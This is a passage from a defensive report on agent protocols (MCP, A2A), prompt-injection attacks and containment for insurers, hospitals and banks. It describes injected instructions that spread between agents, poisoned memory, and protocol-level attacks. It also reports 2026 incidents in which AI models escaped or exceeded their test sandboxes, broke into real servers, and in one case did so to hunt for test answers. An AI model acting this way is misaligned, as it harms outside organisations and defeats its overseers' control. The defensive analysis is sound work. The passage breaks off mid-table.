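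Individual engineers have submitted further proposals, which have no formal standing. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a draft with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Okta, covers agents that act in their own name but not those that act on behalf of a user. An outside service would decide once to trust the platform that hosts the agents. It could then recognise each new agent without an administrator registering it, but would still decide what the agent may do. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions so that a user's authority can pass through a series of agents.

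The OpenID Foundation is mainly identifying gaps and use cases. Its *Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group* lists the contents of a token that passes between agents as one of the problems that existing standards do not settle. The group leaves writing protocols to other working groups. In *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026), a response to a separate NIST request, the foundation argued that makeshift solutions such as manually managed access lists break down when agents work across several organisations. However, existing frameworks can support agents that work within a single organisation, according to the foundation's *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI*.

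A bank that runs its own group of lending agents could start with SPIFFE identities, OAuth tokens that expire within minutes and a broker in front of every tool. This setup seems suitable because the bank controls the agents, the authorisation server and the document store. The AI Act will require traceable records but does not prescribe how agents should identify themselves, so the bank can choose its methods. No finished standard combines all these parts, so the bank would have to write its own rules for how authority narrows when one agent delegates to another. It should keep those rules separate from the agents' code so that it can replace them when a standard arrives.

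## Communication protocols between agents and tools

A *communication protocol* is a shared set of rules for the form of requests and replies. A bank that runs all its own agents can choose these rules itself, but when an insurer's agent needs a document from a hospital's agent, both organisations must use the same rules. MCP connects an agent to tools and data, while Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets one agent find another and give it a task.

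### What a protocol can settle

A protocol can fix the format of messages, so that the receiving software can distinguish text from attached files. It can also fix how agents find each other (*discovery*), which stages a task goes through and which error comes back when something goes wrong. With these rules, two companies can connect their agents without writing special software for the pair.

No protocol can make the other agent competent or honest. In A2A, an agent's owner writes the description of its skills, and the protocol does not test whether the description is true.

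The two sides can also use the same term to mean different things. If the insurer's agent asks for a patient's discharge date, the hospital's agent might return the day the patient left the ward or the day the hospital closed the file. Software that checks only the format would accept either date, so the insurer could pay for days after the patient had left.

### MCP and its July 2026 revision

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. In MCP, a *client* in the agent's software sends requests to a *server*, a program that gives access to a system such as a patient database. According to *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), an MCP server can offer tools, *resources* (read-only data) and *prompts* (reusable instruction templates). The client can request a list of these at any time.

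MCP reduces the number of connections to build. Six agents that all use the same 20 systems could need 120 separate connectors. With MCP, each agent needs one client and each system needs one server, for a total of 26 programs.

Before the Model Context Protocol was revised on 28 July 2026, an agent and a tool server opened a session, and the server had to keep a record of it. Every request now carries everything needed to process it, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Any copy of the server can answer, so a hospital can run several copies and spread the work between them.

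Requests sent over the web must now also include the tool's name in a header, a label outside the main message. A gateway in front of patient records can therefore allow "search" and refuse "delete" without reading the rest of the request. The changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) lists a new error for headers that don't match the message, which should stop an agent from labelling a deletion as a search.

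A tool can also prompt for confirmation before it acts. The server replies that it needs more input, and the client repeats the original request with the answer attached. This is useful for collecting missing details, but it is weak proof that a human approved the action, because the answer comes through the agent.

Another change requires the client to resend a request under a new number if the connection breaks before the reply arrives. The server can't recognise the repeat by its number, so a payment tool still needs the kind of key that Li tested, which means extra work for anyone who connects payments.

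### A2A and the life of a task

According to *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide by Ghumare (2026), an agent using A2A gets the other agent's card, a task number and the states the task passes through. It does not see the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan.

The *agent card* is a file that lists an agent's skills, the addresses where it accepts requests, the protocol versions it supports and the ways to log in. It is usually at a fixed address on the owner's website. A client reads the card, sends a message and receives a direct answer or a task.

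A task begins as "submitted" and moves to "working". It can pause as "input required" when the agent needs more information, or as "authorisation required" when it needs a credential or someone's approval. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and then accepts no more messages. The client can follow progress by checking at intervals, by keeping a connection open or by giving the agent a web address for notifications. The same notification may arrive twice, so the receiving software must not act on it twice.

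Version 1.0, the first stable version, appeared in March 2026. It lets agents offer the same functions in three technical formats, agree on a protocol version and serve several customers from one system. A client can now also list its own tasks, so it can still find them if it loses the task numbers.

Version 1.0 also set exact rules for *signed agent cards*. The publisher puts the card's contents into a standard order and signs them with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. If a fraudster copies a hospital's card and changes only the address, the check fails. Signing is optional, and Ghumare stresses that a valid signature does not show that the publisher is trustworthy. A dishonest publisher can sign a card whose description contains a prompt injection, which then enters the client's model with the rest of the text.

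### One request through both protocols

Suppose an insurer's agent needs the discharge letter for claim 4471 from a hospital's agent. The exchange could go like this:

1. The insurer's software downloads the hospital agent's card and checks the signature. It also checks that the hospital is on the insurer's own list of partners.
2. The insurer's agent logs in with a credential that the hospital issued beforehand, and asks for the letter. The hospital's agent opens a task and returns its number.
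3. The hospital's agent uses MCP to call a search tool on the patient records. The search finds two admissions for the same patient.
4. The hospital's agent sets the A2A task to "input required" and asks which admission the claim concerns. The insurer's agent replies with the date of the operation and the task number.
5. Hospital policy requires the patient's permission, so the agent sets the task to "authorisation required". The insurer asks the patient to approve the disclosure on the hospital's own website, which means the approval never passes through the insurer's agent.
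6. The hospital's agent reads the letter through MCP, attaches it to the task and marks the task as completed. The insurer's software receives a notification and downloads the letter.

The insurer never sees the hospital's MCP requests, so it can't check that the agent opened the right patient's file. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, points out that A2A also does not define what an approval such as the patient's covers, how long it lasts or how anyone can withdraw it. The current draft of the A2A specification forbids agents from assuming that an approval covers later messages in the same task. If the insurer asked for the surgeon's notes before the task ended, the hospital would need its own rule on whether to ask the patient again.

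The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is more exact about errors. If the insurer tries to cancel a task that has already finished, it receives an error. An outsider who asks about the task gets the same "not found" reply as for a task that never existed, because a different reply would reveal that the hospital was handling a request with that number.

### Attacks that follow the rules

Lotfi and colleagues asked what a hostile participant could do while obeying every A2A rule. They used language models to break the version 1.0 specification into 929 statements and to build a map of 37 states and 76 transitions from them. The models then searched the map for attacks that no rule prevented, even with every optional safeguard switched on. The researchers reviewed the 15 distinct candidates that survived an automated check, confirmed 11 and rejected four. They describe three of the confirmed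 weaknesses in detail:

- **Conversations have no owner.** A2A groups related tasks under a *context* number, and the agent may use earlier messages in that context when it answers. The rules protect each task but not the context. Another insurer with its own valid login could start a task in the first insurer's context and receive answers based on that insurer's claims. It could also plant false information there. It would need the context number first, and long random numbers are hard to guess, but one could leak through a log.
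- **Identity gets lost between agents.** Each agent knows only its immediate caller. Suppose the insurer's agent works through a claims platform, which calls the hospital. If the hospital's agent asks for authorisation, the request travels back without any record of who made it. A dishonest platform could ask for a credential in the same way, keep it and use it again.
- **Nobody verifies skills.** An agent can advertise expertise in medical coding, receive patient files, copy them and return invented results. A signed card proves who published the advertisement but not that it is true.

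Among the other findings, updates can continue after a client loses access, and pauses have no time limit, so a claim could wait indefinitely for an answer.

Lotfi and colleagues tested the three detailed attacks in formal models, not on live systems. Each attack worked until they added their proposed fix. Developers can close some of the gaps themselves. For example, the hospital can record who created each context and deny everyone else access to it. But it can't restore lost identities alone, because every agent in the chain has to pass them on, so lost identities are the more serious weakness for regulated work. The researchers reported both problems to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on changes to the specification.

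The problem also affects the organisation's records. Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026) cite this analysis in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* and tested their own clinical system, which did not use A2A. The system's relay took the sender's name from the message itself, and a compromised agent impersonated another in all 100 attempts.

### What regulated work still needs

An extension to A2A can carry identity and authority from one agent to the next. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) presents one built for a simulated medical reimbursement, in which a patient's agent sends a claim through a hospital's agent to an insurer's. Each agent signs its own requests, and a separate piece of evidence records what the patient authorised. The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including altered amounts and replayed requests. The checks took about 5 milliseconds,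 not counting network delays.

In the remaining test, the researchers added the power to approve the reimbursement to the authority that the patient's agent had passed on. The check accepted this because it covered only the order of the participants, not whether that authority had grown.

More seriously, a further experiment showed that the hospital's agent could raise the authorised maximum from €120 to €9,000 and produce valid evidence for the new figure, because all the agents that created or checked the evidence shared one secret key. The insurer's agent found nothing wrong. If the patient's agent had signed the limit with its own private key, the hospital's agent could have passed the limit on but not changed it.

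Standards for delegation between agents and tools are incomplete. The IETF's draft transaction tokens are meant for use within one trust domain, according to *AIP* (2026), a rival proposal for delegation across MCP and A2A. They are therefore not designed for delegation between an insurer and a hospital with separate authorisation servers.

A2A also has no set field for the operation that a client wants. An MCP request names a tool, but an A2A client can make a request in ordinary language, which the receiving agent then interprets. A fixed rule such as "this insurer may request letters but not full records" therefore cannot be applied reliably. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the client names the operation. The receiving agent would use this only to further limit what the client may do, since otherwise a client could gain authority by declaring it.

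Regulated organisations need more fields of this kind. A hospital has to know the case number and the *legal basis* for sharing the letter, which is the ground on which data protection law allows it, such as consent. If one insurer writes "consent" in a field and another puts it in a sentence, the hospital can't apply one rule to both. The next table shows what the two organisations would have to agree on.

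| Question | What A2A 1.0 provides | What the insurer and hospital must add |
|---|---|---|
| Who published the agent card? | An optional signature | A list of publishers they trust |
| What does the client want? | A message, often in ordinary language | A field that names the operation |
| What does an approval cover? | A pause in the task | Scope, expiry and a way to withdraw it |
| Who started a request that came through another agent? | Only the immediate caller's identity | A signed record of the whole chain |
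| Which case is it, and on what legal basis? | Space for extra data, but no set fields | Shared fields with agreed meanings |

Both A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have tests that check whether software follows the protocol. The A2A project has an official compliance suite that runs against a live server, according to documentation on Hex, a registry of software packages. The MCP blog reports that the official Ruby toolkit passed all of MCP's scored conformance tests. Such tests catch malformed messages and incorrect error responses. They can't show that an agent is safe to trust with patient data, because the attacker Lotfi and colleagues describe would pass them all.

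### Proof that a person approved a purchase

Commerce already has the kind of shared extension that insurers and hospitals lack. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant manager's agent that orders an ingredient. The agent checks the stock through MCP and negotiates price and delivery with suppliers' agents through A2A. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) then sets out the checkout data, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supplies proof that someone authorised the purchase.

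A2A alone shows a supplier's agent that the restaurant's agent placed an order, but not whether a person agreed to it. With AP2, the same exchange can include a *mandate*, a verifiable authorisation to pay that a payment company or a court could examine later. The mandate can't show that the buyer understood the terms or that the ingredient was the right one. A similar extension could carry a patient's consent to a disclosure, though hospitals and insurers would first have to agree on what the consent must contain.

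### Who governs the protocols and who uses them

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August. On 17 August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members in December 2025 to more than 250, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*.

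Under shared hosting, no single company can change either protocol to suit its own products, and outsiders can follow discussions about breaking changes. The maintainers of MCP and A2A also have a place to settle overlaps, but this does not guarantee that the protocols work well together. Ghumare notes that developers still have to monitor each layer separately when a request passes from A2A into MCP, and Lotfi and colleagues list attacks that cross from one protocol to the other as a subject for future research.

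Adoption figures mostly count organisations that support a protocol, and a company can support one without running any agents that use it. In April 2026, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporting organisations, while Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) reported over 100 supporting companies. The figure of more than 60 organisations for AP2 also counts supporters.

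Download counts are a somewhat better measure of use. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million downloads a month for MCP's developer toolkits, four times as many as at the start of the year. But one company's automated systems may download the same toolkit thousands of times, so the total doesn't show how many companies use MCP.

The clearest example of A2A in production is in consumer technology, where Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant with the agents inside apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). The Linux Foundation lists insurance and financial services among the fields that have adopted A2A, but it names no insurer or bank in its announcement and gives no volume of cases. That fits the finding by Reid and colleagues that large organisations still rarely connect agents on purpose.

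### Waiting for formal standards or adopting now

A regulated organisation has good reasons to wait before adopting A2A or MCP. Both protocols changed in 2026 in ways that broke existing software. A2A 1.0 altered the structure of messages, and its JavaScript toolkit was not generally released until four months after the specification. MCP removed sessions and began to phase out its logging feature. An insurer that must retest its agents after every major change spends more on such updates than a start-up does. Another change to A2A seems likely, since Lotfi and colleagues want it to carry identity in a core field or a standard extension.

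A formal standard would also have legal value. Under the EU AI Act, a system that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but following MCP or A2A does not create this presumption.

The argument for adopting MCP and A2A now is that organizations would otherwise usually need a private connection for each partner. If ten insurers exchange documents with 40 hospitals, they could need 400 such connections. Like these protocols, a private connection can't ensure that the other agent is honest, and no outside researcher has looked for its weaknesses, whereas A2A's are public. Both protocols also rely on established web security, and changes to them are becoming easier to manage. MCP now comes with a promise of at least 12 months' notice before a feature is removed, and A2A's toolkits can support the old and new versions side by side.

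The case for adopting MCP inside one organisation is stronger, because the organisation controls both ends, can put a gateway in front of every server and can delay an upgrade until it has tested it. A2A is reasonable between two partners that know each other and connect directly, because the immediate caller is also the organisation that made the request. It isn't ready for sensitive cases that pass through intermediaries, or for agents that a client finds on the open web. Even a direct connection needs some work that no standards body will do. Before the first live claim, the insurer and the hospital should write down what "discharge date" means and test that definition on old cases where both already know the answer.

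## Containing an agent that has been compromised

An insurer and a hospital that agree on every definition could still lose patient data if an attacker took over one of their agents. A cautious design assumes that hidden text, a stolen credential, a malicious tool or the model's own behaviour can compromise any agent in the group. Security therefore can't depend on the model refusing harmful requests. *Containment* means limiting what a compromised agent can reach, change or pass on.

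Tests of models that have to defend themselves support this assumption. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from its failures and made more than 20,000 attempts against nine defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary code that checked each reply before delivery, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But the code only had to protect a few known secrets, and a reworded diagnosis would be much harder to recognise.

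The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. Developers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but the NCSC wrote in a post quoted by The Record that prompt injection "will remain a residual risk".

### How an injected instruction spreads

Suppose a hospital uses a group of agents to prepare patient records for a university's research project. A reading agent extracts facts from letters sent by outside clinics, an orchestrator assembles them into a dataset, and a delivery agent sends the dataset to the university. One letter contains a hidden instruction to send a copy of the dataset to another address. The reading agent can't send anything, so it can't carry out the instruction itself. But if it copies the instruction into its summary, and the orchestrator includes that summary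 in its request to the delivery agent, the delivery agent may send the copy.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a group of three agents leaked data even though each agent had its own strong protection against prompt injection. The group's task was to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the orchestrator carried on as planned, but the notification agent received the instruction as part of its request and sent the email. The paper calls this *boundary laundering*, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction when it reaches the next.

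Shared memory can also carry instructions, which may take effect later. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a case from a study by Shapira and colleagues in which someone persuaded an agent to save a link to an online document in its memory. That person later added instructions to the document, which outsiders could edit, and the agent then tried to shut down other agents and sent unauthorised emails. A check of the document when the agent saved the link would have found nothing wrong.

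*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) compared attack routes in a group of six agents that analysed financial documents. Although the agents' prompts included instructions to reject unauthorised requests, attacks succeeded 43% of the time through tool output (such as a retrieved document), 31% through messages between agents, and 19% through the user's own input. Many organisations inspect only user input, which was the least effective route in this test.

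### Why filtering text is not enough

A *text filter* removes or flags instructions in incoming material. Developers can also mark outside text as untrusted, or repeat the agent's real task after it. These methods lower the risk with little overhead. Paul and Nandy's filter cut the success rate of attacks through tool output from 43% to 9.5%.

However, an attacker can try more than once. At 9.5% per attempt, at least one of 20 poisoned documents would work about 86% of the time, if the attempts were independent. Real attackers also learn from their failures, while many tests use a fixed list of attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which used a small model, the average success rate against existing defences rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with attacks that adapted to the defence. *Defending Against Prompt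 Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reports a harsher test, in which a powerful model wrote the attacks using full information about the defences. These attacks succeeded 94% to 99% of the time against three common filtering and marking methods, compared with 100% when there was no defence.

A filter is worth having against careless or automated attacks, but a hospital shouldn't treat it as a reason to give an agent more authority.

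### Limits outside the model

*Isolation* means running each agent in its own sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps its software from reaching the host machine or the other agents' files. In Maiti's design, the sandbox adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, which is negligible compared with the half-second or more the model takes to respond. An isolated agent can still use its legitimate channels, including its messages to other agents.

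*Network segmentation* divides a network so that each agent can connect only to listed destinations. The hospital could give the reading agent no outside connection and let the delivery agent reach only the university's server. Neither agent could then send the copy in the example to the attacker's address, whatever the model's output. But a hijacked delivery agent could still send the university the records of patients who hadn't agreed to take part. The lists also need updating when outside services change their network addresses.

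The system must check an agent's permissions at every call. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which cyber agencies from five countries co-wrote, describes a customer-support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool that the agent uses. Because the system still relies on the earlier approval, the attacker can change customers' accounts and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at every call and using narrow credentials would have blocked much of this, but not a harmful request within the agent's permissions.

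Outside tools need vetting because a tool's output and description both enter the model as text. The five agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, regular rechecks, and plain descriptions, since agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. They also warn of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a name that resembles a real one. Vetting a tool doesn't make its output safe, because an approved search tool can still return a web page written by an attacker.

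### Separating instructions from untrusted data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes how the agent itself works. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor that builds on it, CaMeL uses two models and a layer of ordinary software:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted content. It writes a short program that sets out the steps.
2. A second model reads the untrusted content and extracts the values the program needs. It has no tools.
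3. The software runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks it against security policies before each tool call.

Hidden text in a letter can corrupt a value, such as a diagnosis, but it can't add a step to the program. The policies cover some of the remaining risk. For example, a policy could forbid the agent from sending any value from a patient's file to an address that came from a letter.

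This protection works within one agent. In the experiment with the job applicants, all three agents used CaMeL without extra policies, and the attack still succeeded at the boundary between two of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that if a hierarchy has at least two agents, one of its tools returns untrusted data, and agents can freely pass results to each other, then some user request will let that data alter an agent's plan.

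Multi-CaMeL splits each request between agents into two parts. One contains the orchestrator's instruction, such as "send the attached dataset to the recipient". The other contains the dataset itself, which is never given to the receiving agent's planning model. The software rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool. It also preserves the record of each value's origin as the value moves between agents.

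Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on five models, with 949 attacks on each model in each setting. Without CaMeL, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL on each agent separately, 0.2% succeeded, all involving boundary laundering. With multi-CaMeL, none succeeded. The attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection, so the benchmark is too easy to show how the strongest models would fare against a determined attacker. The stronger argument for multi-CaMeL is that its design does not depend on a model recognising an attack.

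Agents protected this way complete fewer tasks. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the total drop was about 14 points. If the same drop applied to a bank with 500 loan applications a day, its employees would have about 70 more to finish each day. The planning model has to write its program before it sees any data, which is hard when the next step depends on what a document contains. Better models seem to handle this better, so the drop will probably keep shrinking.

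Other strict defences can interfere more with an agent's work. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a single agent completed fewer than 30% of its tasks under one tool-permission system, although the agent used a small, old model.

Multi-CaMeL also leaves an attacker some influence. If the program includes a patient only when a letter records consent, a forged letter can get the patient included. This is called *branch steering* because the attacker chooses among steps that the program already contains. Only a check against an independent consent register would catch the forgery.

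### Combining the defences

Paul and Nandy tested four defences one at a time and then together. The table shows how often attacks succeeded through each route.

| Defence | User input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Text filter at every agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
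| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Alerts on unusual messages | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

No single defence covered every attack route. For instance, signed messages did nothing against a poisoned document, and the filter did nothing against attacks through messages. Paul and Nandy give 4.2% as the overall success rate with all four defences, but the rates in the last row average about 3.2%.

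The strong result for signed messages seems unlikely to generalise. A signature stops one agent from posing as another, which is what a compromised agent did in Alzahrani and Alaskar's clinical system. But an agent misled by hidden text will still sign its harmful message with a valid key.

The test also used models from 2024 and a fixed set of 50 attacks for each of 14 methods. It did not measure how many legitimate tasks the group still completed. The filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless material. If that rate applies to each message and a case involves 15 messages, about 30% of harmless cases would trigger at least one false alarm. A hospital that adopted the whole set of defenses would need to measure this to know how much work the agents save.

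### Nine agents and the US health-privacy rule

Maiti shows what containment involves in a working system. The deployment consisted of nine agents at a company whose subsidiaries supply software to large hospital networks. Such companies must follow the Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, which sets requirements for protecting electronic patient data. The rule predates agents and does not mention them, so Maiti worked out which of its provisions each threat could breach:

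| Threat | Part of the Security Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed credentials | Access controls | One agent's settings file contained 12 keys |
| Misuse of the power to run commands | Access controls, information access management | An agent runs commands for a stranger |
| Data leaving over the network | Transmission security | An agent sends query results to an attacker's address |
| Hidden instructions and false identities | Access controls, security training | Someone takes the owner's display name and gives orders |
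| Excessive database access | Audit controls | An agent returns records without restriction |
| Settings that drift apart | Periodic evaluation | A security fix reaches some agents but not others |

A compliance officer can use the table to see where to look, but it does not establish that a particular control would satisfy the rule. Maiti's first and last rows come from problems in the company's own system. An audit in March 2026 found four serious faults, all of them exposed credentials or files that other programs could read. Exploiting them did not require a sophisticated attack, and they had little to do with AI. The company fixed all four the same day, though some less serious findings remained open.

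Maiti proposes four layers of containment: a sandbox for each agent, a separate program that holds the credentials, a list of allowed network destinations, and labels that mark outside text as untrusted. Maiti considers the labels the weakest layer, since they work only if the model treats the marked text as untrusted. The other three layers are meant to limit the damage when it doesn't.

The company had not finished building the full design. After 90 days its agents still ran on ordinary virtual machines with firewalls, network logs and some filtering, and the company aimed to migrate them. Maiti matches the layers to 11 cases from Shapira and colleagues' study and counts nine as covered, but one of those nine was helpful behaviour that needed no defence. The coverage is also untested, because nobody repeated the attacks against the full design.

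The AI agent that carried out the audit could log in to all nine machines, which makes it the best target in the system. The company limits the agent's permissions and keeps logs that the agent can't alter. An ordinary scanning program could have found the exposed files without creating that risk.

### Models that left their test environments

Two disclosures in July 2026 showed that an agent can get out of control without an outside attacker. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that several of its models had left an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks.

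OpenAI's technical report in August revealed that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had said in July that its security team discovered the activity internally, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know about the breach of Hugging Face until a week after it happened.

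Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 of the company's own test runs, including six in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration by Anthropic and its testing partner gave them access. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had so far managed to contact had not noticed anything.

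These models were doing tests that rewarded breaking into systems, without the safeguards that customers' versions have. The rate was also low, at six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a hospital's agent would misbehave, but they are much more informative about containment. OpenAI's isolation failed against a capable model, while Anthropic's environment was not isolated in the way its staff believed. A hospital can easily check for Anthropic's kind of mistake by trying to reach the internet from inside each agent's environment before the agent starts work and after every change.

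The European Commission has responded by using its new powers over the developers of the most advanced models. Its AI Office had sent some developers requests for information by early September (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). On 9 October, the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). Days later, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026).

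In early December, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The main legal doubt is whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. These duties fall on model developers, so the outcome won't directly change what a hospital or bank has to do.

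### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, almost three months before the disclosures, the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, an intelligence alliance known as the Five Eyes, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It was their first joint guidance on agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026). The agencies group the risks into five kinds:

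- **Privilege.** An agent has more access than its task requires.
- **Design and configuration.** The system has weak foundations, such as permissions that it checks only once.
- **Behaviour.** An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way. One told to keep a server running might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- **Structure.** The links between agents and tools let one fault spread to the rest.
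- **Accountability.** A decision passes through so many agents that nobody can tell which one caused an error.

In one scenario that combines these risks, an organisation gives an agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts so that it can approve purchases, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent. The equivalent in the hospital or the bank would be an agent that started with one narrow job and gained more access each time somebody found it convenient.

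The agencies conclude that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, that excludes work with patient records and credit decisions. The guidance is voluntary, but a firm that ignored it and then suffered a breach would have to explain why.

A regulated firm could still make a reasonable case for giving agents riskier work. The guidance itself recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well for high stakes. These approvals would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions. After the OpenAI incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and expand the agents' autonomy as confidence and assurance matured, which leaves room for riskier work later. Human staff also fall for forged letters, so keeping agents out does not remove the risk.

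It is hard to show that assurance has matured. The best results for separating instructions from data come from benchmarks, and Maiti's full design was still being built. Approval by several agents provides less protection than it seems to, because models often make the same mistakes and the approval request can contain a hidden instruction. OpenAI took a week to learn what its agents had done, even though it has far more security expertise than most hospitals.

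The agencies' advice is therefore the right default for any agent that both reads text from strangers and can do something irreversible. It seems too strict where a firm can show that a hijacked agent could do little harm. For each agent, the firm can assume that an attacker controls it completely and write down the worst it could do with its tools, network connections and messages. The hospital's reading agent could at worst return false facts about the patients whose letters it reads, and checking against other records may catch these errors. The delivery agent could disclose thousands of records, and the hospital could not undo the disclosure. The hospital could remove the delivery agent, let the other agents prepare the dataset on their own, and have an employee check the finished file and send it to the university.

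## Records from which a decision can be reconstructed

Suppose the hospital's reading agent returned false information about a few patients, and the employee who checked the finished file missed it. The hospital would later have to find out which letters the information came from, which agent introduced the error and which patients it affected. It could do this only if the agents' records were accurate and detailed enough to reconstruct what happened.

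### Debugging logs, audit records and explanations

A *debugging log* helps developers fix software. For a loan application, it might show that a request to a credit bureau timed out and that the second attempt took four seconds. Developers can tolerate gaps in the log and delete it once they have fixed the fault.

An *audit record* is evidence for people who did not observe the agents' work, such as internal auditors, regulators or a court. It must establish which agent did what, on whose authority and on what basis.

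The organisation owes the person affected an *explanation*. An applicant who is refused a loan needs a few true reasons in plain language, not a list of tool calls. The lender still needs the audit record to write the explanation, because otherwise it can only guess at the reasons.

Companies can easily mistake a debugging log for an audit record. When Guda and colleagues built their credit system, they found that most agent frameworks produced logs good enough for debugging, but none recorded each decision in a way that could support a refusal notice.

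Adding more entries to a log does not make up for a missing field, as Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Auditable Agents*. Suppose a bank requires an employee's approval for every loan above €5,000, but its log has no field for approvals. An auditor can't tell whether any of those loans complied, even if the log has millions of entries. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record.

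Missing steps cause similar trouble. In another of their examples, a log shows that an agent read customer records and then sent an email, but leaves out that a policy check blocked the first version, that the agent reworded it and that a person approved the second. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell a routine email from an attempt to get around the check.

Software is not much help in filling gaps in the records. On a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, the best of three early methods identified the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Newer models probably do better, but they can't recover a field that was never recorded.

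### An audit trail that named the wrong agent

A record can also be detailed and false. Alzahrani and Alaskar demonstrated this in November 2026 with Connexin, their own system for clinical research. Connexin keeps each agent in its own container on a separate network. All messages pass through a relay, which checks whether the sender may send that type of message to that receiver and writes the result in a ledger. Although the system had passed all its own tests, a compromised agent could impersonate another, so the ledger could be wrong.

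The researchers then assumed that an attacker fully controlled one agent, the worker. They ran twelve attacks from inside its container, 100 times each, first against the original relay and then against a hardened one.

| What the system should ensure | Attacks | Successes, original relay | Successes, hardened relay |
|---|---|---|---|
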